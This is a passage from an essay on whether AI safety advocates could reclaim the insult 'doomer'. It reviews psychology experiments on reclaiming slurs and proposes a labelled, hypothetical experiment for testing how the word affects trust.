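Experts were harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 of them to read one of four texts, ranging from a dramatic account of the near future to an ordinary *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Field criticizes name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" but did not test either word.

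### Calling oneself by the insult

Experiments on reclaiming labels have mostly tested slurs. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues ran ten for *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013). The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* describes the first. Volunteers named an insulting word for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the other half a time when it had none. Those who recalled their group having power were more willing to use the word for themselves. In a similar experiment, only the group's power made a difference, not the individual's.

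In later experiments, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a derogatory word, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the word seemed less negative. Descriptive words such as "woman" did not have these effects. Two of the experiments averaged about 74 participants and found medium-sized effects, of roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2023), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, repeated part of this work with 158 gay men. Each man recalled a time when he had called himself a homophobic slur, when another gay man had called him one, or when a heterosexual man had. On a seven-point scale of negativity, the slur averaged 4.33 when the man had used it himself, 3.93 when another gay man had used it and 6.25 when a heterosexual man had. Feelings of power followed a similar pattern, and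 a second study of 99 gay men gave much the same results.

These effects are very large, but memories are a poor way to isolate the effect of a word. In the first study, 85 per cent of the memories involving a heterosexual man described open hostility, compared with 11 per cent of the memories of self-labelling. A joke among friends feels better than an attack from a stranger for many reasons besides who controls the word. In the second study, Bianchi and colleagues excluded 235 of the initial 340 people because they had not experienced all three situations, so the results describe men who were already comfortable enough with a slur to have used it to describe themselves.

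The men's feelings also did not show whether outsiders accept the word. Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024) tested observers more directly in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*. They had 276 people read about a man or woman who used a plain label such as "gay", the reclaimed label "queer" or a slur. Observers did not see people who used the slur as more powerful, and they thought gay men who used it had less agency, meaning less capacity to act for themselves. Each of the six versions of the story had only about 46 readers, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, its results conflict with Galinsky's.

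In another experiment, sexual minorities were more likely than heterosexual people to see a gay man's use of a slur for himself as powerful, and less likely to find it offensive. Reclaiming a label may therefore reassure the group long before it improves outsiders' opinions.

### Why "doomer" may behave differently

Unlike a slur such as "queer," which insults people for who they are, "doomer" insults them for what they think. Someone can drop all prejudice against gay people without changing any opinion about the future, but to stop looking down on doomers, a critic may first have to decide that their forecast is reasonable.

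Popa-Wyatt notes that the effects Galinsky found also fail to appear when the contempt a label expresses seems deserved. Critics who think doomers are frightening the public for no reason will see their own contempt as deserved, and doomers would not answer that charge by using the word proudly.

Reclaiming "doomer" is also difficult because critics accuse AI safety advocates of being powerful. Looking stronger helped gay people out of a low position, but David Sacks could see a confident public campaign to reclaim the word as more evidence of what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

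Reclamation might still work. Trump supporters adopted "deplorables", which also attacked their politics. But laboratory studies have mainly tested a different kind of word, and even for those words the results for observers are mixed.

### How to test "doomer"

A simple experiment would show half the participants a news item about an "AI doomer" and the other half the same item about an "AI pessimist", then ask how much they trust the woman it describes. Each participant should see only one label, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. If "doomer" lowered trust, the cause could be the contempt in the word, or participants may have assumed she was sure everyone would die and distrusted her for that.

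To separate the two, the experimenter has to state her view. Some readers of each label would learn nothing about her forecast. Others would read that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and others that she puts it at 90. Everything else in the article would stay the same. The average trust scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Label | No forecast given | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
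|---|---|---|---|
| "AI doomer" | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| "AI pessimist" | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In both columns that state a forecast, the label "doomer" lowers her score by 0.3 points. Across each row, raising her forecast from 10 to 90 per cent lowers her score by a full point. When no forecast is stated, the labels differ by 0.8 points, so the extra 0.5 probably comes from what readers assume a doomer believes.

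The experimenter could test that explanation by asking readers in the first column to guess her forecast. If trust falls steadily by one point as the forecast rises from 10 to 90 per cent, a loss of 0.5 points corresponds to a rise of 40 percentage points, so guesses should average about 40 percentage points higher for the "doomer" than for the "pessimist". If the guesses were the same, the extra distrust would need another explanation.

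She could reduce the 0.5 by stating her forecast whenever she speaks, even if journalists still call her a doomer, but removing the 0.3 would require a different word or a change in how people hear "doomer". Adding another group that reads about her with no label would show whether "pessimist" also does some damage.

Nobody seems to have published such a test of "doomer", though it would not be very expensive. If scores typically vary by about 1.5 points from person to person, detecting a gap of 0.3 within one column takes roughly 400 readers per version, or 2,400 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited twice that many for their last experiment.

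An experiment in which people read a calm article calling a woman a "doomer" would measure the effect of a single encounter with the word. It could not reproduce years of mockery on social media, and some readers would never have seen the word before. The experiment should ask readers whether they trust her and, separately, whether they support a proposal she makes in the article, such as letting outside inspectors into AI companies, because they might distrust her and still support the proposal.
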